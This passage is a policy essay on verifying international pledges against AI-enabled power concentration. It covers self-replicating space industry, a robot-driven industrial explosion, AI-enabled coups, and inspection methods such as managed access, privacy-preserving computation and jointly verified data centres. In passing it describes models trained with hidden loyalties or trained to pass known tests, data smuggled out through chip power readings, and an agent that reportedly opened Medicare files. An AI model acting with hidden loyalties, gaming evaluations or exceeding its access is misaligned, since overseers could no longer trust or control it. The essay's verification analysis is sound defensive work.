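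An inspection mission also has to reach the site, which can take years. The Moon is a few days away, but NASA's Messenger spacecraft took six and a half years to reach orbit around Mercury. By the time a mission that slow arrived, the outpost in Armstrong and Sandberg's model would already be producing mirrors. Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) introduces a podcast on why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its large Starship rocket is flying. Other countries might then have to buy seats on American rockets to inspect an American installation. A pledge could solve this by guaranteeing transport, or by requiring that inspectors and their cameras travel with the first shipment.

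Stricter rules would need a new agreement, and the record is discouraging. The Moon Agreement of 1979 set stricter rules for resources in space, but 80,000 Hours reports that the largest space powers did not join it.

### Industry that builds more industry

Robots could transform the balance of power without leaving Earth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. The estimate is based on American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. They can be used to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots supplied the labour and it made all its own inputs. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* adds cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and more labour-intensive methods, and arrives at a doubling time of four to eight months.

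The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that machines able to build more machines would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not be enough. Factories are therefore worth watching as well as laboratories. A reader who shared Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. The analyses also start from full automation, which no country has reached.

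An ordinary economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, metals and power stations to grow this fast. Anyone trying to reach maximum growth would first have to redirect output towards machinery, and orders for steel and machine tools would show this before total output had risen much. Energy would be the tightest limit, so new power stations would be another early sign. Binder argues in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* that scarcity of raw materials is not a hard barrier, so an inspector could not count on a shortage to stop the project, though new mines and refineries would still be visible.

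The project's land use and heat would eventually reveal it. Suppose a robot industry starts with 10 megawatts and gets its power from solar farms that yield an average of 20 watts per square metre of land. The table shows how long it would take to reach 10 terawatts, about half of humanity's current energy use.

| Power used | Land for solar farms | Time left if it doubles yearly | Every four months | Every month |
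|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 0.5 km² | 20 years | 6.7 years | 20 months |
| 10 gigawatts | 510 km² | 10 years | 3.3 years | 10 months |
| 1.3 terawatts | 66,000 km² | 3 years | 1 year | 3 months |

The site would look like any large factory at 10 megawatts, but at 10 gigawatts it would be obvious in satellite images, with half the doublings still to come. Waste heat becomes a global problem later. If humanity's present power use of 20 terawatts doubled six times, it would release about 2.5 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, slightly more than the heating effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Solar farms would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway.

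But all of this is legal. Forethought stresses that a country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. A bloc with more than half of world output could do this if growth kept accelerating and the bloc stopped its technology from spreading. The most telling sign might be a government blocking nearly all exports of robots and AI, even to friendly countries. Those exports would be very profitable, so the government would be giving up income to preserve a lead. But governments also restrict exports for ordinary security reasons, as the United States already does with AI chips.

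A company would have to move faster. Forethought imagines one with $1 trillion of equipment, a monopoly on the best AI, and nine months before competitors catch up. Its equipment would have to double every month to overtake the $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world, since nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion. The author thought such fast growth unlikely soon after human-level AI, but later found it more plausible if AI had first improved itself very rapidly.

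No published scheme would verify a limit on this kind of growth, but *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests a rule that inspectors could try to check. Rival powers would agree to grow in proportion to each other, and would retaliate against small breaches before one side gained a decisive lead. Inspectors could compare each side's electricity, metal output, machine tools and robot production every few months. According to the paper, the rule works only if each side can observe the other's strength and no single breach can be decisive. If each side doubled in size every month, one that concealed its growth for a quarter would be eight times as large as at the start, so quarterly statistics would be useless.

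### Automated forces and the seizure of a state

A group that wanted to seize power would need much less land, metal and electricity. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) of AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful models. To succeed, the plotters would have to put AI into armed forces or government offices, gain the right to direct enough of it, and stop other soldiers, courts and officials from intervening.

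Military procurement leaves the most evidence. A government has to order, pay for, store and train with its drones and robots, which usually takes years. Budgets and satellite images may show how many there are. Contracts can show more important facts, such as whether one supplier or office has sole control over software updates. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A large automated force that answers to the head of government's own office would be a serious warning sign, although many countries have presidential guards and secret units for lawful reasons.

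Command rights are harder to see and can change in minutes. Auditors would need to know who can give orders to the machines, who can override a refusal and who can replace the software. They could stage exercises in which a commander gives an unlawful order, and check that the systems refuse it. They could also compare the software on a sample of machines with an approved copy. If 5% of the machines carried altered software, a random check of 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the result would be out of date as soon as the software was updated, so the force should accept an update only if several independent institutions have signed it. These checks are inferences from practices in other fields, such as requiring two people to launch a nuclear missile.

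Concentrated access to AI could make a small group better at strategy, hacking and propaganda than the rest of the state. Signs of this would appear in records of who uses which models: one office with a version that never refuses a request, a growing share of a developer's computing reserved for one minister, or a powerful model that the legislature and the courts are not allowed to use. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip supplies across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. That would make a lead harder to build up and any remaining exclusive access more noticeable. Developers also have legitimate reasons to restrict a dangerous model to a few users, so an auditor would have to check whether those users include people who could oppose the government.

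A foreign inspector would probably see very little of this, because no government wants a rival to know how it commands its weapons. *AI-Enabled Coups* assigns most oversight to developers and institutions within the state, and does not describe how countries could check each other. A legislature, a court or an independent auditor with the necessary clearance would have a better chance of seeing it, unless the group in power had already captured that body. Foreign governments could at least require that such bodies exist and that they publicly confirm, at fixed intervals, that they still have access.

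### The three projects compared

The warning times in this table are rough inferences, and all of them assume that somebody is looking.

| | Space expansion | Robot industry | Seizure of a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary steps | Launch a first factory, make collectors from local material, expand the power supply, launch probes | Automate production, shift output to machinery, expand energy supply, keep technology from rivals | Automate forces or offices, concentrate command and access, stop others from intervening |
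| Visible signs | Launches, growing arrays, waste heat, large launchers | Power stations, machine-tool orders, mines, land use, blocked exports | Procurement, single suppliers, changed command rules, exclusive models |
| Similar lawful activity | Asteroid mining, Moon bases, orbital data centres | Investment booms, rearmament, data-centre construction | Military modernisation, emergency powers, security restrictions |
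| Likely warning | Years from the first factory, hours from the start of a mass launch | Years at yearly doubling, months at monthly doubling | Years from procurement, minutes from a change in command rights |
| Existing checks | Launch register, tracking, untested right to visit | Trade and energy statistics | National audits, legislatures and courts |
| Verification proposal | None in the studies of space expansion | Proportional growth suggested, without an inspection scheme | Domestic safeguards, without checks between states |

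### Why an enormous project could begin quietly

A Dyson swarm would be the largest thing humans had ever built, but the decision to build it could be made in one conversation and the design work done in an ordinary data centre. About 400,000 people worked on Apollo at its peak. Assuming that one chip could do the work of ten engineers, 40,000 chips could do as much work as they did, and their activity could look like a lawful customer's. The blueprints would also be easy to hide, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that all the data a replicator needs could fit into a few grams of storage.

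Replacing engineers with AI would also leave fewer potential whistleblowers. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that in a company staffed by AI, there could be no humans who know the important secrets, so human spies would have nobody to recruit.

A secret project would be most exposed while testing its hardware. No sensible controller would send an untested self-copying factory to an asteroid or rely on robot soldiers that had never trained. Prototypes fail, need spare parts and use up materials, and some tests have to take place outdoors or in space. If inspectors learned from these tests what share of its own parts the factory could make, they would have years more warning than if they waited for a launch. Better simulations could reduce the number of tests, but skipping them all would be a large risk.

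A controller might also start with no forbidden plan. The forum post describes a company that becomes the largest asteroid miner, starts making solar panels to power its mines, and ends up about five years ahead of everyone else. Its owners could then decide to take the rest of the Sun's energy. Before that decision, even inspectors with complete access to their files would see an honest mining business, so a pledge would have to limit how far ahead anyone could get, whatever they intended.

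## Letting rivals inspect each other without exposing secrets

A limit on how far ahead anyone may get would require each side to show the other how strong it is, which is what governments most want to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict between inspection and secrecy is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. An inspection thorough enough to prove that a military base holds no banned missiles may also reveal to an enemy how to attack the base.

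In their model, one state might secretly arm while another monitors it. The monitoring has to be good enough that the first state expects to lose by cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the second would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

Suppose a deal would save the two states 100 units in total, and the monitoring state will give up as much of this as it must to stop the other from cheating. Each attempt at a secret programme costs 10 units, and success is worth 500. A cheating state loses the 100 units if inspectors catch it. It also loses them if it succeeds, because the new weapon would reveal the breach. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 500 − 10, or 40 units, and inspectors can deter it by catching a third of failed attempts. At a 20% chance of success, the expected gain is 90 units, and inspectors would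 have to catch 88% of failed attempts. If monitoring that caught more than 60% would also make an attack tempting, the two states could agree in the first case but not in the second. The numbers are illustrative, and the formula is Coe and Vaynman's without its discount for later payoffs. Very capable AI could make the second case more common by helping secret programmes succeed sooner.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat and even if the monitoring were imperfect. This is why engineers look for checks that reveal the answer to one question and nothing else.

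Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the programmes was also in charge of his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. The evidence that he was protecting his regime is good, because captured recordings include discussions of how inspections might endanger it. Coe and Vaynman also claim that this conflict between inspection and security explains a substantial share of all failures to control arms. That claim is less well supported, since they tested it in only three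 historical settings.

Besides secrecy, unwillingness to negotiate can be an obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that a technical solution matters only once both sides are open, at least in principle, to a deal.

### What an inspector could take away

Unlike a photograph of a missile, a copy of a model's weights gives an inspector the thing being inspected. The inspector's country could run the model the same day, without paying to train it, and could remove its safeguards. If the pledge was meant to keep dangerous AI in few hands, an inspection that leaked the weights would cause the spread it was supposed to prevent.

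Algorithms are harder to protect because an inspector can remember them, and a few pages can explain a training method that saves a developer years of work. Yet an inspector checking that a training run used only approved methods, as MIRI's draft agreement would require, has to learn what the methods were. Fist and colleagues think some of this worry is exaggerated. They argue that most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical measures of AI progress, so publishing them would be unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. That is plausible for general measures, but less so for a method that one company has only just discovered.

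Even the location of a military data centre may be secret. Harack and colleagues note that armed forces which depend on AI chips will not want a rival to know where all those chips are, since the rival could use a complete list to choose targets. They suggest that inspectors could check a data centre built into shipping containers, which the army would then move to an undisclosed place with monitoring devices still attached. The devices would have to be designed so that their data did not reveal the location. If one recorded exactly when it sensed a loud noise or an electromagnetic pulse, a rival could compare that time with other recordings and work out where the container was.

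Pledges not to seize a state are the clearest case of Iraq's problem. To find out whether an automated police force would obey one man over the courts, an inspector would have to study how the government protects itself. A ruler with foreign enemies, whether or not he planned to seize power, could refuse that inspection for the same reason Saddam did.

### Managed access

States already use managed access, which means inspection under rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to the pledge. The Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access, lets a country request managed access to protect commercial secrets or knowledge that would help others build a bomb. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to showing whether a listed substance is present, but the host must still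 make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

Nobody has carried out such an inspection at an AI data centre to check an international pledge, but the same steps would apply. The two sides would first agree on a narrow claim, such as that a hall contains 10,000 chips of a declared type and no others. The host would then cover its screens and remove papers. Inspectors would enter by an agreed route, count the racks, open some at random, and compare the serial numbers and cables with the declared plan. They would take photographs with a camera that both sides had examined. If the host kept one room closed, it might let the inspectors measure the electricity and data going into it.

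Harack and colleagues think this part needs no new technology, because nuclear inspectors already know how to check buildings and equipment against a plan. The inspectors could leave seals and cameras that would reveal tampering with the machines, but not what the machines were computing. They would work intensively at first and return occasionally after that. They would return when the operator wanted to replace equipment, at random, or when the other side demanded a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a place where it suspects a breach.

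Covering secrets during an inspection works when they are separate from the evidence, as when a permitted missile stands beside a place where a banned one might be. With software, the evidence is often itself secret. An inspector testing a model for a hidden loyalty needs its weights and training data, so hiding them would prevent the test.

### Equipment that both sides can examine

Any device that takes readings inside a rival's data centre might be used to spy if the inspectors built it, or might give false readings if the host built it. Both sides therefore need to be able to examine it before they rely on it.

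AI chips are the hardest thing for rivals to inspect without exposing secrets. They are among the most complicated objects people make, their makers guard the designs, and Harack and colleagues say nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. New security features would also need the cooperation of firms such as Nvidia and Huawei, and it would take several years to get enough of the new chips into use. Separate devices that sit beside the chips can be much simpler. Engineers from both countries could make them together in an older factory, because a sensor or a network device does not need the most advanced circuits. Harack and colleagues think such devices might be designed, built and installed within months with a serious effort, though they say the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown.

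The parties could also use sampling, where one side might make twenty identical devices and let the other choose ten to take apart and ten to install. If the maker had altered two, there would be only about a 24% chance that both escaped dismantling, and inspectors could repeat the check with every batch. This proposal is an inference from how inspectors sample other equipment. Sampling would not expose a flaw that neither side knew how to recognise. For such flaws, Harack and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find mistakes. Rivals can do this kind of engineering jointly, as American and Soviet teams did with nuclear verification equipment during the Cold War.

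According to Harack and colleagues, someone who can read a chip's power use a thousand times a second can use the readings to smuggle out data, even if the chip encrypts everything it works on. Averages over a longer time do not carry the same danger, but they are less useful. The experiments that recognised training from its electric current relied on brief drops that an average would hide. One solution is to keep the detailed readings secret and have a trusted computer analyse them, so that the inspectors see only its conclusion.

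### Computations that reveal only the answer

That computer would perform what cryptographers call a privacy-preserving computation. As Lawfare describes it, one party runs a program on its private data and shows the other party only the result, along with proof that the right program ran on the right data.

Suppose inspectors want to check whether a training run stayed under 10^24 FLOP. The developer first sends them hashes of its training records. Both sides then read and approve a short program that adds up the operations in the records. A protected computer checks the records against the hashes, runs the program and prints "yes" or "no". The inspectors never see the model, the data or even the exact total.

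In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. For large AI models, though, purely mathematical proofs still take so much computation that protected hardware is the practical choice, and a state might break into that hardware.

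The answers also reveal information. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but twenty well-chosen questions can single out one possibility in about a million. Harack and colleagues warn of this risk in checking one country's declared power grid against another country's intelligence. The inspecting side could choose the data it submits so that the replies reveal where the large power users are. The host might in turn learn how much the other side's spies already know. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions and how often anyone may ask them.

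Inspectors need to keep the content of their tests secret, because a developer that knows exactly how its model will be tested can train it to pass. But then the developer cannot be sure that the tests do only what the inspectors claim. Harack and colleagues propose that both sides examine the machinery that runs the tests, while the test content stays secret. They also suggest developing further tests to check whether an evaluation serves its stated purpose, though they accept that these may never be perfect.

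### The jointly verified data centre

Harack and colleagues would combine these pieces in what they call a neutral mutually verified data centre. The rival states would build, maintain and guard it together, and it would run their most sensitive checks without letting either see the other's data. It would also rerun samples of declared work. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, discusses similar arrangements. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* lists jointly operated data centres among the brief's techniques for protecting secrets.

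The joint centre might check a model that a government intends to use for directing its police in the following way. During training, the government's data centre produces hashes of the code, data and weights, using either security features in the chips or devices in the network. The government later sends encrypted copies of the files to the joint centre, where a program confirms that they match the hashes. The other side sends its tests, also encrypted. The joint centre then looks for training examples that reward obedience to one official, tests how the model responds to unlawful orders, and releases only the agreed result.

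A design like this would greatly reduce the conflict between transparency and security for declared models, but it could put both rivals' most valuable secrets in one building. Harack and colleagues cite research finding that few institutions, if any, can withstand sustained attacks by the world's most capable attackers, and both states would have a strong motive to attack the centre. The host country could also seize it if the agreement collapsed. Ambiguous results would be hard to resolve, because interpreting them might require someone to look at the underlying data, which the centre is designed to prevent.

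Nobody has built such a centre. Some leading chips already support confidential computing, but Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for the centre among the research still to be done.

### What the Oxford report assumes, and where its method stops

Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed conditions that would make verification harder. They assumed that developers could train large models across distant sites, and that better algorithms would rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to regulate in detail. The table gives their judgments about whether states could verify different kinds of agreement.

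| Kind of agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI knowledge or chips | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources in a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on data-centre computing | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The last row matters most for a pledge not to seize power by force. Harack and colleagues say AI in mobile devices is hard to regulate because of both technical limits and political sensitivity. Inspectors can seal a data centre and leave sensors inside because it stays in place, but a drone moves around, may receive new software in the field, and has to keep its position secret. A sensor that reported on the drone's behaviour could help an enemy find it, and an inspector who examined the drone closely would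 learn how to defeat it.

They recommend that states regulate earlier steps where possible, such as making chips and training models. The parties could check a drone's model while the model is still in a data centre, and might also count the drones. Neither check would show who commands the drones, and a coup would depend on that.

### Three precedents

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has the most generous inspection right. It bans military bases and weapons tests on the continent, and each of its main parties may send observers to any station, at any time, with complete freedom of access. The Outer Space Treaty's right to visit other celestial bodies is weaker, since it depends on reciprocity and advance notice. Governments have used the Antarctic right since the 1960s. They had little to lose by granting it because the stations held scientists and fuel, and very little a rival would want to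 steal. They also agreed to it before anyone had built anything there worth hiding. Parties to a space pledge could agree to inspections similarly early, but AI developers and their governments already have plenty to hide.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is closer to the problem, because the two sides were enemies and the objects to be inspected were secret. It banned a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial processes. It later asked for access to only one missile factory, and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of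 the permitted missiles made there.

Soviet leaders also changed their minds. They concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to conceal waste and incompetence, and that embarrassment would not weaken the country. Both governments understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but accepted this because the remaining risk was small. The sensor is an early example of a check that reveals only the agreed answer, and states used it in practice. But it recognised a physical object with a fixed size and shape, and AI models have no such outline to distinguish a forbidden one from a permitted one. The two sides also destroyed their missiles in front of witnesses, whereas a government that deleted a model in front of inspectors could keep a copy.

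IAEA safeguards cover the widest range of civilian industry. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts, take samples and leave seals and cameras. Harack and colleagues credit safeguards with making trade in civilian nuclear technology possible, because sellers could be more confident that buyers would not use it for bombs. Iraq nonetheless concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and the Additional Protocol followed in 1997 to help inspectors look for undeclared work. Accounting for chip time is similar to accounting for nuclear material, except that an unused hour of chip time disappears, while missing plutonium still exists somewhere. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of ready-to-use plutonium within about a month, which would be too slow for chips, because 5,000 diverted chips could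 finish a forbidden training run in under a week.

| Precedent | What inspectors could do | Why hosts accepted it | Where the comparison with AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Visit any station at any time | The stations held few secrets | Data centres are full of secrets |
| INF Treaty | Watch missiles being destroyed, visit declared sites and monitor one factory on each side | The sensor and the limits on access protected other weapons | Models have no visible type and are easy to copy |
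| IAEA safeguards | Check accounts, take samples, leave seals and cameras | Members gained access to civilian nuclear technology | Computing leaves no material to weigh, and states with nuclear weapons are largely exempt |

The exemption in the last row is a serious problem because an agreement on AI would have to bind the two strongest parties, the United States and China, above all. Both have nuclear weapons, so the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites they choose to offer. Harack and colleagues note that, on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never significantly restrained an important military technology for which they had no substitute. Biological weapons were easier to give up because the great powers still had nuclear ones.

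Inspections can also stop, because even well-tested verification depends on both governments wanting to continue. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts how, a year after invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty had already collapsed.

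### Can Washington and Beijing verify anything?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks rivals cannot verify each other's AI pledges. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that he contrasted AI with the Cold War nuclear rivalry, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He also said that China had already rejected a slowdown. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he argued that China would race ahead if American companies paused.

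Sacks is right about the present, and the Oxford judgments in the table support his claim. But his remark is a poor guide to what the two countries could do after several years of work. Cold War negotiators had the same difficulty at first. A missile freeze failed in 1964, but missile limits succeeded in 1972, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites. Better instruments would not address Sacks's other argument, that China would refuse to slow down anyway.

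Others expect China to negotiate in bad faith. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, recommends a narrow dialogue combined with strong pressure through export controls. Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, shares this distrust but still wants an agreement. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, she accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough that keeping the agreement makes sense. The two countries would agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on which work would slow or stop when those signs appeared. Coe and Vaynman's model supports her in that it doesn't require perfect monitoring, but it also shows that the monitoring she needs might reveal more than either country would tolerate.

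Chinese statements are also mixed. The Associated Press quotes Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, as saying the need for cooperation is growing. An account linked to Chinese state media said the United States must first show that safety rules bind its own companies. Showing this would also be a form of verification, and the United States could begin it alone, for example by publishing what outside auditors find at American developers.

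In the Safe AI Forum's November paper, Shih and colleagues, a group of American and Chinese researchers, take a more practical approach. They sort the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they consider complementary. Judging by the names, the methods described above divide roughly along these lines. Oversight would rely on people with access, such as inspectors or embedded evaluators. Proof would rely on computations that confirm a claim without disclosing the data behind it. Infrastructure would rely on chips, network devices and shared facilities that make cheating harder or leave evidence of it.

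On that reading, oversight can start soonest and can follow up an unexpected clue, but it exposes the most secret information. A proof exposes very little, but it can't reveal anything outside the question it answers. Shared infrastructure could make the proofs trustworthy, but someone has to build it and both countries have to trust it. Shih and colleagues also want research and development on verification that both countries can trust, and say that government authorities and industry will need to take part.

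### The talks through November 2026

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Chinese officials announced that the two countries would begin a dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observed that Beijing had presented this as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement. By mid-September the talks had made little progress. Later that month, at the White House, the two leaders agreed on a system to alert each other to AI incidents, though Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

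On 10 November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to use their next meeting to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in charge, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. Bessent called this a dialogue on "superintelligence", but the Trump administration uses that word for AI in general, so the name does not mean that they were negotiating about building AI far more capable than any human.

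Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, found that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account but is less specific and doesn't mention military operations.

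Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). VOA reports that he had also said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with the race for better AI and said the United States must stay ahead in that race.

None of the reported terms provides for verification. The incident channel relies on each government to report its own accidents, and a government hiding a forbidden project would not disclose it there. The United Nations brief similarly says that national rules requiring developers to report on themselves do not replace outside checks. Exchanging test methods would be more useful, because inspectors from both countries would need to agree on how to test a model before they could agree on a result.

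The promise about military decisions would be very hard to check even if the two governments wrote it down. They would have to define "major" operation and "involvement". If an officer approved 600 machine-chosen targets in ten hours, he would have one minute for each, yet each would still be logged as a human decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear rules reserve certain decisions for humans. An inspector would need to know what the officer saw, how long he had and how often he refused, and no army is likely to show a rival such records. Unlike the pledge about launches beyond Earth orbit, this one involves no large physical step that outsiders could watch.

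IFP recommends that the United States use the dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. As a modest first step, engineers from both countries could test seals, sensors and managed access together in a small data centre built for the purpose. It would hold neither country's secrets, so the engineers could safely try to defeat each other's equipment.

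## Weighing the evidence and responding in time

Even if engineers from rival countries built inspection equipment that both governments trusted, it would protect people only if somebody could act on its readings before a forbidden project became irreversible. A verification regime also has to deter cheating, because a controller that expects to get away with it may well try. No regime has yet been tested on either requirement for a pledge of this kind, so the calculations below use invented figures for illustration.

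### Stopping a project in time

The other parties must detect a project, confirm what it is, and stop it before it reaches the point of no return.

Suppose a controller starts training a forbidden model on 10,000 undeclared chips. Training takes 290 days, and nobody can undo the result once the model exists. If the other parties need 20 days to confirm a suspicion and 30 days to stop the work, they have to find the site within 240 days. If their search has the same chance of succeeding each day and takes 60 days on average, the chance that they find the site too late is e^(−240/60), or about 2%. With 29,000 chips, training would take 100 days, so they would have 50 days to find the site and a 43% chance of being too late. With 100,000 chips, training would take 29 days, and they would be too late even if they found the site on the first day.

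Real investigations have been slow. American suspicions about the North Korean tunnels at Kumchang-ni became public in August 1998, but inspectors did not enter the tunnels until May 1999. Twelve weeks passed before Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had opened its Medicare files.

Nobody knows exactly when a project would become irreversible, so the parties should plan for the earliest plausible date. A space project might give years of warning, but command of an automated army could change in minutes, which would still be too fast for any inspector to respond. The parties would have to prevent such a change, for example by requiring several institutions to approve any transfer of command.

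Resident inspectors would shorten the confirmation step, because nobody would have to negotiate their entry. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that they work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them, and examine the hardware. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from such inspectors to taking off from an airport without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is fair for declared data centres, but undeclared ones would have no resident inspectors.

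The parties could also make the project take longer. In nuclear negotiations, breakout time is how long a country would need to make the material for a bomb once it stopped obeying the rules. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep this at a year or more. For AI, Scher and colleagues estimate that breakout might take a decade or more if the world gave up its AI chips and the factories that make them. But their draft agreement for MIRI lets the chips keep running. They accept that this shortens the breakout time, but think strong monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would make up for it.

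### Making cheating a bad bet

Suppose a controller gains *G* if its project succeeds and loses *L* if others stop it, both compared with keeping the pledge. If the chance that others stop it is *p*, cheating has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. This is negative only when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is 50% if *G* equals *L* and 99% if *G* is 99 times *L*.

Harsher penalties barely lower the threshold when the prize is that large. Doubling *L* would lower it only from 99% to 98%, and lowering it to 90% would require a penalty eleven times as large. Reducing the prize can work better. In the resource-sharing example, each side already expected half of everything and valued further gains less and less, so the threshold was only 7.5%.

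The chance of stopping a project is also lower than the chance of detecting it. If the other parties have a 95% chance of detecting a breach, an 80% chance of confirming it in time, and a 90% chance of then stopping it, *p* is about 68%.

This model leaves out a good deal. A leader acts on what he believes *p* to be, so a regime that would catch him 95% of the time will not deter him if he thinks he can outwit it. The model also assumes a single attempt. If the penalty for failure is so small that a controller can keep trying, ten independent attempts with a 5% chance of success each give it about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. And *L* is what the decision-maker loses, which may differ from what the country loses. A ruler who expects to go to prison when he leaves office may have little to lose by trying to stay in power permanently.

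The model's most serious omission is fear of the other side cheating. In the model, keeping the pledge is safe, but a government that suspects its rival of cheating may expect to lose everything by waiting, and might then cheat even though the odds are poor. Verification can reduce this motive by showing each side that the other is keeping its word, which is a reason to share reassuring results as well as alarms.

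### Checks that fail together

Combining mediocre checks is attractive because together they can miss far fewer breaches than any one of them alone. If three independent checks each miss 40% of breaches, the chance that all three miss the same breach is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%.

In practice, the checks may share weaknesses. A power sensor and a network tap would, for example, if both relied on the same jointly run data centre. Suppose a shared weakness defeats all three checks in 10% of breaches, while each check alone still misses 40% of all breaches. Together they would miss about 13%, twice as many as before. If the shared weakness affected 20% of breaches, they would miss 21%.

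Shared weaknesses matter even more when the deterrence test requires near certainty. Six independent checks of this quality would detect more than 99% of breaches. But if a shared weakness caused all of them to fail in 1% of breaches, adding more checks with the same weakness could never raise detection above 99%. The parties would do better to add a different kind of evidence, such as reports from technicians, who can reveal a hidden hall of chips whether or not the power sensors work.

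### What an alarm means

Adding checks also adds false alarms. Suppose one of 1,000 sites is breaking the pledge, and a test flags 80% of violators and 1% of honest sites. On average it would flag 0.8 violators and 9.99 honest sites, so the chance that a flagged site is the violator is 0.8/(0.8 + 9.99), or about 7%.

If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flagged the site, the chance of a violation would rise to about 86%. But inspectors who waited for both tests to flag a site would miss 36% of violators. They could use a single positive test to decide where to look, and require much stronger evidence before anyone punished the owner.

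Two governments could also disagree in good faith about the same alarm. The 7% figure assumes that one site in a thousand is cheating. A government that already believed one site in ten was cheating would put the chance of cheating at 90% after the first test. A similar disagreement arose over Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Rivals should therefore agree beforehand on how often each test is wrong, and publish test results from sites where both sides know whether there is cheating.

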